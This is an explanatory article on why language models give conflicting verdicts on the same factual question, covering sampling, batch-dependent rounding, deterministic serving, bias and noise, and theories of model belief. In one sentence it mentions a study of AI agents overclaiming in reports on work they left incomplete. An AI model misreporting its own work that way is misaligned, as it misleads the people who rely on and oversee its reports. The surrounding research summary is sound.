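# When an AI model gives opposite answers to the same factual question: measuring, judging and reducing the variation

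## How the same question gets opposite answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Companies build chatbots, search tools and fact-checking services on these models, and many people now ask them whether a claim is true. A model may give different answers when asked the same question again. Engineers who run the models call this nondeterminism. People who study judges and examiners have long seen the same problem in humans, and call it noise or unreliability.

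In June 2025, in the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, about an account named Daily Iran Military. One reply called it "the official account of Iran's military", while another said it was "not the official Iranian military account". The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported both replies in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), for which it reviewed about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the war. The lab also compared 312 replies about one AI-made video of a wrecked airport and found that some confirmed the damage and others denied it, occasionally within the same minute.

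Those users did not all use the same wording, and they asked in different threads, so part of the conflict may come from the questions. *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) ruled out differences in wording by giving ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business journals and repeating the exact same prompt ten times for each. For several hypotheses, ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times, according to Cicek's account in SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times the answers kept changing*.

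A verdict is the model's answer about a factual claim, classified as true, false, uncertain or declined. A run is one query to the model, with no memory of earlier ones. Two runs can end in opposite verdicts for different reasons, such as differences in the processor's arithmetic or a news page that went online between the runs.

### Sampling and temperature

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A part of the software called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation repeats with the longer text. The number of possible texts grows very fast with length. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token continuation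 can take about 9.5 × 10^93 forms.

The decoder usually samples, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. Suppose a model must answer in one word and gives the token "true" a probability of 0.60 and "false" a probability of 0.40. Over many runs, it will answer "true" about 60% of the time and "false" about 40%, without any change to the model.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every score by the temperature T and then applies softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay at 0.60 and 0.40. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, or about 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. At T = 0.2 the exponent is 5, and the rescaled probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Because division by zero is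 undefined, "temperature zero" conventionally means that the decoder always takes the most probable token. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

Lowering the temperature has much less effect when the two tokens are almost equally likely. If their probabilities start at 0.51 and 0.49, a temperature of 0.2 raises the first only to 0.55, which limits how much a lower temperature can reduce the variation.

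The random numbers used in sampling come from a deterministic generator. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a run becomes repeatable once someone fixes the generator's state (through a number called the seed), the model's weights, the input text, the decoding settings and the numerical environment. A researcher with a private machine can fix all of these, but a customer of a hosted service controls only the wording of the question and perhaps the seed.

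### Reasoning traces that branch early

Many current models write a reasoning trace before giving a verdict, rather than answering in a single word. The trace is working text that can run to thousands of tokens. Each token may be a random draw, and it becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. Two runs that first differ at the fifth word can therefore go on to raise different considerations and reach different verdicts.

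The verdict probability, p, is the share of runs in which the model would call a given claim true if it were run an unlimited number of times. For a one-word answer, p is the probability of the token "true" at the temperature in use. When the model writes a trace first, p is the average of that probability over all the traces it might write. Suppose that in half of the traces the model starts by recalling a source that supports the claim, and 95% of these end in "true". In the other half it starts by searching for exceptions, and 25% of these end in "true". Then p = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60.

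The overall probability of "true" is again 0.60, but in this simple version, the probability when the model reaches the verdict token is either 0.95 or 0.25. An auditor who reads the token probability from a single run will see one of these two numbers, never 0.60. Whatever one thinks of beliefs that form only during the reasoning, estimating p therefore requires repeated runs of the whole answer.

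### Rounding differences at temperature zero

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, the same question often gets different answers. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1000 + 4 = 1004 and rounds it to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token and typically stores the results in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three decimal digits.

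This usually does no harm, because the most likely token remains the most likely. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two answers to the same question that were identical up to one word. At that point in the first answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first answer and "have" in the second, and the texts diverged from there.

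Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under twelve hardware set-ups, which differed in the type of processor, the number of processors and the number of requests handled together. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation in accuracy across the twelve set-ups was 9.15 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes long reasoning traces, and 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. The larger figure needs some care because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same reasoning model varied by 1.04 points. Still, long traces seem to give small errors more chances to matter. When the researchers switched to 32-bit arithmetic, nearly all the variation disappeared.

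Rounding also affects answers at ordinary temperatures, though less visibly. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded four models' token probabilities, instead of their finished texts, while changing the other questions running on the same processor. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted appreciably, and those close to 0 or 1 shifted far less. The decoder therefore draws from slightly different probabilities in each run. When a verdict has a probability near 0.60, the random draw will usually cause much more variation than the shift in probabilities.

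One would expect verdicts to change mostly when the probability is close to 0.5, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this pattern for Jev, a decision model that attaches a probability to each verdict. Jev ran the same set of chemistry gradings five times and changed its verdict at least once on about 3 percent of the items. All of those items had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5.

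### The other requests in the batch

Rounding explains why the order of additions matters, but not why the order would differ between two identical requests to the same server. The usual explanation was that the many cores of a graphics processor, or GPU, work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation, in which thread scheduling determines the order of summation. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published Horace He's post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which quotes their explanation and disputes it.

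He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

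The post challenges the usual explanation with a small experiment in which multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same result every time, to the last bit. Parallel cores make results vary only in operations that add up the cores' contributions in whatever order they arrive, and computing the next token's scores from a prompt normally involves no such operation. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it returns exactly the same outputs.

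A server processes many users' requests together in a batch to use its hardware more productively, and the set of requests in each batch varies. The small programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, divide up their work according to the size of the batch. Each core can compute a whole sum when there are many requests, but with few requests some cores would stand idle, so the kernel splits one sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. This changes how the numbers are grouped, and therefore how they are rounded. The post demonstrates this by computing the first row of a matrix product alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differ by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms run to a million. The answer a user gets therefore depends on how busy the server was, which nobody outside can see.

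The remedy is to make the kernels batch-invariant, so that the additions for any one request always happen in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. This requires changes to three operations: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. For normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the model, each sum stays on one core. For matrix multiplication, the kernel uses one configuration for every size, which makes it about 20 percent slower than the standard library. Attention, the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones, is the hardest to fix because long texts have to be split. The solution is to fix the size of the pieces instead of their number, so a text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The usual method might split the same text into four pieces of 250 under one load and divide it differently under another.

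With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. The post reports the slowdown from a second test, which sent 1,000 requests to a smaller model on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, about 1.6 times as long as the standard software took.

The diagnosis has held up well, and it fits the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, which varied batch size among other things. But the 80 distinct texts do not represent 80 different claims about the world. Where the Feynman texts first diverge, both versions are true.

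### Deterministic serving since then

Developers of serving software took up the work within the month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program that many organisations use to run models. The mode slowed ordinary traffic. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found that a single request for determinism forced everything in its batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 percent. At that time, engineers used such modes mostly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (August 2026) put the loss at up to 74 percent and proposed keeping the fast kernels and padding the batches to fixed shapes, because most fast kernels process a token the same way wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape.

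Good kernels alone are also not enough. *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism has to hold across the whole serving engine, because the engine may split a long prompt at different points, or recompute text it had earlier kept in memory, and so give the same kernel different input. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that even with batch-invariant kernels, the engine's choice of kernel and settings still depended on the batch. They replaced the few values that carry this dependence with constants tuned in advance to the expected traffic. The time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard engine, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. So by November 2026 determinism had become fast enough for ordinary service, at least in tests on two large open models. The guarantee holds only within one deployment, so another model version or another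 arrangement of processors may give a different answer. The engine also slows down if the traffic drifts away from what the constants were tuned for.

The same study has the best measurement of how much the batch affects final answers. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through the standard engine at temperature zero under three levels of load (8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once). For one model, some of the text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5 percent. For the other, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. Accuracy was between 93 and 95 percent in every mode, deterministic or not.

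Hosted services can be less steady than that. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models judge which of two answers to a prompt was better, running each model ten times on Google's cloud platform at temperature zero with the model version constant. Between 0.13 and almost 10 percent of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model and the test set. These rates do not carry over directly to factual claims, because near-ties are probably common in judgments of quality and Ayyagari did not isolate the causes. Verdicts were more consistent in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by AI agents on work they had left incomplete. It classified each report eight times, and all eight classifications agreed for 705 of them.

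*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against removing the variation, on the grounds that determinism hides a model's uncertainty, but accepts that determinism is useful for debugging and regression tests.

### Changes in the input and in the model

The variation described so far can happen even when the question, the model and the material it reads stay the same. In deployed products, these also change, and setting a seed or using a batch-invariant kernel doesn't prevent that.

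Search results are the plainest example, because a chatbot that searches the web adds what it finds to its input, and a new page can reverse its answer. In the airport video case, X users had attached a community note (a correction written by users) to the original post by 2:39 p.m. Grok began citing the note at 2:40 and cited it 67 times in replies that called the video inauthentic, although DFRLab found that some later replies still called the footage real. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact set up a similar comparison deliberately. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about false claims just before publishing an article on each claim, and asked again afterwards. All the models that had mistaken a fake picture of an aeroplane window for a real one corrected themselves once the article was online. Those reversals were welcome, but in another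 case Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces, which differ from what ordinary users get. Google added that the models were out of date and that the Gemini website had consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. These objections are a fair reason not to assume that results from one version of a product apply to another, but they don't account for the reversals.

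A single product name may also cover several models, with the provider's software sending different requests to different models. Hydari and Iqbal list such routing among the serving conditions that a seed usually cannot control. Suppose 70 percent of requests go to a model that calls a claim true with probability 0.9, and 30 percent go to a model that does so with probability 0.2. The product as a whole then has p = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Its answers therefore vary a good deal more than those of either model, even though both models are fairly steady.

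Over longer periods, the model behind the name changes. Joshi and colleagues note that providers may install a new version without announcing it, and that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI returns a code with each answer, called a system fingerprint, that helps trace such changes. In its main runs, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used an alias for Jev that always points to the latest version and did not log which version answered, so a change could have gone unnoticed. A separate check of 2,250 requests on the same day found only one version.

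Finally, the answer can depend on the user, because earlier messages, stored memories and the language of the question are all part of the model's input. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes an AI-made video of people pledging allegiance to Mojtaba Khamenei, the son of Iran's Supreme Leader, which Grok sometimes identified as fabricated and sometimes treated as real. It also reports that users who asked about one video in different languages received different answers. Two such users may each get the same answer every time they ask, even if their answers contradict each other.

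### Verdict probability and disagreement rate

The verdict probability, p, describes one claim under a stated wording, model version and level of web access. Sampling and batch effects make verdicts vary between runs even when p stays the same. A new search result or an unannounced model update changes p, so an audit that spans such a change will mix verdicts from two different values of p.

If a run can return only "true", with probability p, or "false", two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either run can be the one that returns "true". This disagreement rate cannot exceed 0.50. Before the community note appeared, 34 percent of Grok's replies about the airport video confirmed damage at one airport or another. If one treats those replies as runs on a single claim, a generous assumption given the differences in wording, p was about 0.34 and two users had a 2 ×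 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.45 chance of getting conflicting answers.

When there are more than two possible verdicts, the disagreement rate is 1 minus the sum of the verdicts' squared probabilities. A model that answers true in 60 percent of runs, false in 20 percent and uncertain in 20 percent has a disagreement rate of 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56.

In practice p is an estimate from a few runs. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, ran each input three times and recorded the proportion of runs that gave each verdict. It also reported the share of claims on which all three runs agreed. Shares of that kind are popular and easy to misread, because they fall as the number of runs goes up:

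| Verdict probability p | Disagreement rate | Chance that 3 runs agree | Chance that 10 runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The disagreement rate does not depend on the number of runs when estimated by counting pairs. If ten runs give seven true verdicts and three false ones, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs conflict, a rate of 0.47. Putting 0.7 into the formula instead gives 0.42. This method tends to give too low a rate because it in effect also compares each run with itself.

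### Bias and noise on a single claim

A disagreement rate carries no information about which verdict is right. To bring that in, let t stand for the truth of the claim, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and consider only the verdicts true and false. The error rate is the share of runs with the wrong verdict, and it splits into two parts:

error rate = (p − t)² + p(1 − p)

The identity follows from algebra. For a true claim, the right-hand side is (1 − p)² + p(1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − p, the share of runs that answer "false". For a false claim, it is p² + p(1 − p), which simplifies to p.

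The first part of the error rate comes from bias, the error that remains after averaging many verdicts. The second part is noise, the unwanted variation among verdicts that should be the same, and it equals half the disagreement rate. Suppose the model calls a claim true with probability p = 0.7. If the claim is true, the error rate is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. If the claim is false, the error rate is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. The noise is the same in both cases, so someone who only compares the model's answers with one another can't tell whether the claim is true.

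The bias term is a squared distance, not the error rate that would remain after a majority vote. With p = 0.7, a vote over very many runs returns "true" every time, so its error rate is 0% if the claim is true and 100% if it is false.

Similarly, on a fully deterministic server, p is either 0 or 1 for a given prompt, so the noise term is zero and any remaining error is bias. Accuracy hardly changed in the tests by Xin and colleagues, perhaps because removing the noise made some answers consistently right and others consistently wrong. A model can also be consistently wrong without a deterministic server. In the 2025 round of the study by Cicek and colleagues, ChatGPT gave the wrong verdict in all ten runs on 13.9 percent of the hypotheses. It also leaned heavily towards "true", and was right on only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support.

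A leaning of that sort is an average over many claims, whereas the identity concerns bias on one claim, so a model can be biased on individual claims without leaning either way overall. Suppose a model has p = 0.7 on a true claim and p = 0.3 on a false one. The gaps p − t are −0.3 and +0.3, so the average bias is zero and the model has no overall leaning towards "true" or "false". The bias term is still 0.09 on each claim.

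## Deciding what the model believes

Suppose a model calls a claim true in 60 percent of runs and false in the other 40 percent. An auditor can report this without mentioning belief, but questions such as whether the model lied, or changed its mind when a user objected, are hard to ask without it. There are at least six possible accounts of what the model believes. Its belief could be its latest answer or its most frequent one. It could be a degree of belief of 0.6, equal to the probability that the model calls the claim true, or some other degree of belief that an observer has to infer from many kinds of response. It could be a state that a researcher reads from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Or the model may have no belief about the claim.

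Philosophers call a degree of belief between 0 and 1 a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain thinks rain somewhat more likely than not. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean this literally, as a fact about the model. They think such credences plausibly exist but find the current evidence inconclusive.

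### Theories of belief

On a dispositional theory, believing that a shop is closed means being disposed to act and react accordingly, for instance by saying so when asked and by going elsewhere for milk. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, also counts dispositions to have certain thoughts and experiences. He argues that such a theory handles "in-between" cases well, where it is not quite right either to say that someone has the belief or to deny it. A model that gives one answer 60% of the time and the opposite answer 40% of the time looks like such a case.

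Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), both this view and dispositional theories that leave out experience imply that a range of artificial systems could have beliefs. Representationalists also require a suitable state inside the system. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describes this as a contrast between superficial accounts, which identify belief with a pattern in behaviour, and deep accounts, which identify it with whatever causes the pattern.

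In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) applied both interpretationism and representationalism to language models. They concluded that the models meet key conditions for having internal representations of the world, but that the evidence on their dispositions to act was inconclusive. Much of the newer work in this section aims to provide clearer evidence on those dispositions.

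### The latest answer and the most frequent answer

An answer can be sincere without reflecting a settled belief. In ordinary conversation, people take a sincere answer as what the speaker believes, and doing the same with a chatbot has some appeal because the user sees only one answer. But Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal and yet tend to act as if they thought otherwise. He distinguishes what someone judges in the moment from what they lastingly believe. Treating a model's single answer as its belief would also imply that the belief sometimes depends on how busy the server is. A single answer is at best evidence of a momentary judgment.

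Taking the most frequent answer removes such accidents. It is also close to how some researchers use the word "belief". Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, infer beliefs from answers alone. They cite Schwitzgebel's criterion that a model believes an answer, as far as behaviour goes, if it consistently gives that answer or an equivalent one when asked directly. However, a majority is a weak form of consistency, since 51 percent counts the same as 99 percent. The majority answer is also hard to establish. If the verdict probability is 0.6, ten runs produce a tie 20 percent of the time and a majority for "false" 17 percent of the time.

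Majority answers can also contradict one another. Suppose a model says that each of two unrelated claims is true in 60 percent of runs, and that both are true in 36 percent. Going by the majority, it believes each claim but disbelieves that both are true. Degrees of belief of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36 are consistent, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This is a good reason to think in degrees of belief when a model's answers conflict.

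### The verdict probability as a credence

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the most careful argument for reading a credence from the model's own answer probabilities. They start from the question "Is it the case that p?", where p stands for some claim, and add up the probabilities of every way of assenting ("yes", "indeed") and every way of dissenting ("no", "never"). The credence is then

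credence = assent / (assent + dissent)

If a model assents to a claim with probability 0.45, dissents with probability 0.30 and avoids the question with probability 0.25, its credence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. The calculation leaves out evasions because a model may decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the claim. Hofweber and colleagues also leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure that", so that researchers can later check whether the model's expressions of certainty match its credence.

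The definition does not guarantee that the credences are consistent with each other. A model that leans towards "yes" might assent with probability 0.6 to both a claim and its negation. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument about accuracy to explain why they regard this as a failure of rationality. One can score a set of credences by adding up the squared distance of each from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever of the two claims is true, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The second pair is more accurate in either case, so a system that aims at the truth should not hold the first.

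Hofweber and colleagues think that purely pre-trained models generally have no beliefs, because these models are trained to predict text rather than to be truthful. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas a false internal state in such a model may still predict text perfectly well. They think later training that rewards truthful answers may create beliefs. Their definition also covers only what they call revealed belief, so it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

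How often a model gives an answer across repeated samples helps predict whether that answer is correct. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* derived confidence from the agreement among sampled answers for eleven models on nine sets of reasoning problems, and this confidence matched the share of correct answers better than existing methods that adjust a model's confidence afterwards. But a number can predict correctness without being the model's degree of belief. A forecaster who assigned every answer the model's overall accuracy, say 0.7, would be perfectly calibrated on those questions without knowing anything about any particular one.

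### Why sampling frequency is not credence

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use the term "sampling faithfulness" for the assumption that a model's answer frequencies equal its credences. They point out that much research on repeated sampling makes this assumption without stating it. A credence expresses uncertainty about the world, whereas answers vary between samples because the decoder draws at random. Answer frequencies could still match credences, but nothing in how a model works makes them match.

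Temperature is the simplest case of the problem. In the earlier example, lowering it from 1 to 0.2 raised the probability of "true" from 0.60 to 0.88. If frequency were credence, a customer could make the model more convinced of a claim by changing this setting. The definition by Hofweber and colleagues avoids this particular problem because it uses the model's probabilities before any temperature adjustment.

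The best strategy for answering questions can also make a model's answers consistent when the model is uncertain. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in each of many claims and gets a reward for each correct verdict. If it answers "true" in 60 percent of runs, to match its credence, its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent. If it always answers "true", its expected accuracy is 60 percent. A model that maximizes its expected reward will therefore give the same verdict in every run, even though it is far from certain.

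Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a formula that covers all these cases. Let z be the model's credence. The logit of z is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(z / (1 − z)), which is 0 when z = 0.5 and about 0.41 when z = 0.6. The probability that the model says yes is then given by

logit Pr(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

The number b controls how sharply the answer responds to the credence, and a shifts the model towards yes or no. The frequency equals the credence only if a = 0 and b = 1:

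| Credence z | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 5 | a = 0, b = 20 | a = −2, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.9997 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99998 | more than 0.99999 | 0.9999 |

So a model that says yes in 60 percent of runs might have a credence of 0.60 or 0.52. In the last column, a model with a credence of 0.60 splits almost evenly, because its threshold for saying yes is about 0.60. This threshold, the credence at which yes and no are equally likely, has a logit of −a/b, which is 0.4 here. A temperature of 0.2 would also produce the 0.88 in the third column, because dividing the scores by 0.2 multiplies the log-odds by 5.

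Matta and colleagues tested whether answer frequencies at least behave like credences. They sampled 16 answers per question from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and took the share of the most common answer as its confidence. Some questions had two steps, and the model was also asked the second step separately, with the answer to the first supplied. Anyone who can answer the whole question can answer the second step, so confidence in the second step should be at least as high. It was lower on 31 percent of the questions. Rewording a question also changed the confidence by 0.16 on average.

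Some of these violations are probably due to chance. With 16 samples, a share near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.12, so two questions with equal underlying confidence will often come out in the wrong order. But Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops were substantial. They note that a violation could mean either that the model's credences are inconsistent or that its frequencies do not express them. In both cases, an auditor should not assume that a verdict probability of 0.6 follows the rules for credences.

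### One credence behind many kinds of answer

Several kinds of answer together might reveal a model's credence, even if the frequency of one kind does not. Smolin and Wilder treat the credence as a hidden variable that affects every response a model gives about a case, with some noise in each. If a model acts on something like a belief, a single number per case should be enough to predict its responses to quite different prompts.

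They tested this in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- **Medicine.** The model had a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- **A game of deception.** The model had a partial transcript of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify hidden "werewolves", and the unknown was whether a particular player was one.
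- **Social science.** The model had a description of a survey experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case at temperature 1. Three prompts asked for a likelihood, one as a numerical probability, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among probability ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other twelve asked for decisions under stated conditions. Four gave a probability above which the model should act, four specified how bad the two possible mistakes were relative to each other, and four offered a bet. Smolin and Wilder matched these so that the same credence should lead to the same decision in all three framings. For example, a bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking if the probability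 of winning is above one third. The same threshold applies when wrongly failing to act is twice as bad as wrongly acting.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to part of the data and then predicted responses on cases they had held back. They inferred each case's credence from the three likelihood answers to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They measured accuracy partly by the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the responses. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

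For the most capable models, the formula's predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two framings and tested it on the third, or fitted it on two domains and tested it on the third. Adding a second hidden variable or replacing the formula with a more flexible curve did not noticeably improve the predictions.

Weaker models often acted in ways that looked contradictory, such as requiring a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed differently. They may still have had a single belief about the case, because one credence with a different threshold for each framing could produce the same behaviour. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder illustrate, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions and was little affected by framing.

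For an audit, the most practical finding is that the best models' answers to a single prompt asking for a numerical probability predicted their other responses almost as well as all the remaining answers together did. Smolin and Wilder found that this stated probability recovered more than 90 percent of the predictive performance above chance. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be (0.87 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or about 93 percent. For weak models, the stated probability was a considerably poorer summary.

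Strong models also came closer to answering yes whenever the credence passed a threshold, which corresponds to a large b. Their yes-or-no answers then carry little information about the credence except when it is near the threshold. If factual verdicts work the same way, a strong model that contradicts itself about a claim probably has a credence close to its threshold for calling something true, and asking for a probability will be more informative than counting verdicts. This is an extrapolation, because Smolin and Wilder studied decisions about uncertain individual cases, whereas a fact-checking claim often has an answer the model could have learned. Their results also concern only prediction, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that the models believe anything.

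### Beliefs that form during a run

When a model reasons before answering, it is harder to assign it a single credence for each claim. In the earlier example with two kinds of reasoning trace, one kind ended in "true" 95 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, so the verdict probability of 0.60 described neither. One could say that the model has a credence of 0.60, or that each run has its own belief and 0.60 is the average.

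Smolin and Wilder examined this with a branching test on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For 30 cases in each domain, they sampled five pieces of reasoning about the unknown, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability, which gave 750 stated probabilities per model and domain. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that shared a piece of reasoning would be no more alike than answers that did not.

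About half of the variance in the stated probabilities for a case came from which reasoning trace the model had written. If the stated probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, differences between traces contribute a standard deviation of about 10 points and differences between answers after the same trace contribute another 10, since 10² + 10² is roughly 14². The proportions are nearly the same in the invented example above, where the variance of the verdicts is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which 0.35² ≈ 0.12 comes from the difference between the two kinds of trace.

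In a further test, Smolin and Wilder gave the model all 16 prompts after the same piece of reasoning. The model's answers to some prompts generally predicted its answers to others better when both followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. This is the best support for taking a single run's answer seriously as a belief, because the reasoning seems to change how the model will respond to other questions in that conversation, as a change of belief would. Answers that followed different reasoning usually still had some predictive value, so runs of the same model also have a good deal in common.

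So when two users get opposite verdicts, the model may hold a fairly coherent belief within each conversation. If so, the conflict is more like a disagreement between two people with the same education than one person's indecision. Only two models were tested, neither among the strongest in the study, so it is unclear how far this applies to current systems that write much longer traces.

### Reading a belief from the activations

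A researcher with access to a model's activations can look for a belief before the model answers. After the model has read a claim but before it produces any text, its activations are the same in every run, apart from rounding differences. A belief read at that point would hardly vary between runs, so the conflicting verdicts would arise later, as the model generates its answer.

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that takes the activations as input and learns to tell true statements from false ones. The difficulty is knowing what the probe has found. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

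- **Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly right about claims on which one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and probability, and should not change when a sentence is reworded without a change in meaning.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it in producing its output, so that altering it changes what the model writes.

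Their earlier tests of a published probe showed that accuracy alone is not enough. The probe was over 80 percent accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, so it had not detected a general representation of truth. Many other properties coincide with truth on a set of well-known facts, including being easy to verify online.

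Herrmann and Levinstein turned to activations partly because they doubted that anyone could infer stable beliefs from a language model's behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that reason, at least for capable models. But the coherence requirement applies equally to beliefs inferred from behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use probes to measure another kind of stability, which is whether a model's belief persists when other statements are assumed. Their probe assigns each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither. Statements it classifies as true count as beliefs, and those it classifies as neither count as open questions. To test a belief P, they pair it with every other belief and open question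 x and probe the sentence "Given x, P". The graded stability of P is the share of these pairings in which its probability stays above a threshold, set at the lowest probability of any belief. A belief that stays above the threshold in 176 of 200 pairings has a stability of 0.88.

Beliefs that look equally strong in isolation can differ in stability. Across twelve open models, the probability of a belief by itself typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Average stability was typically 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

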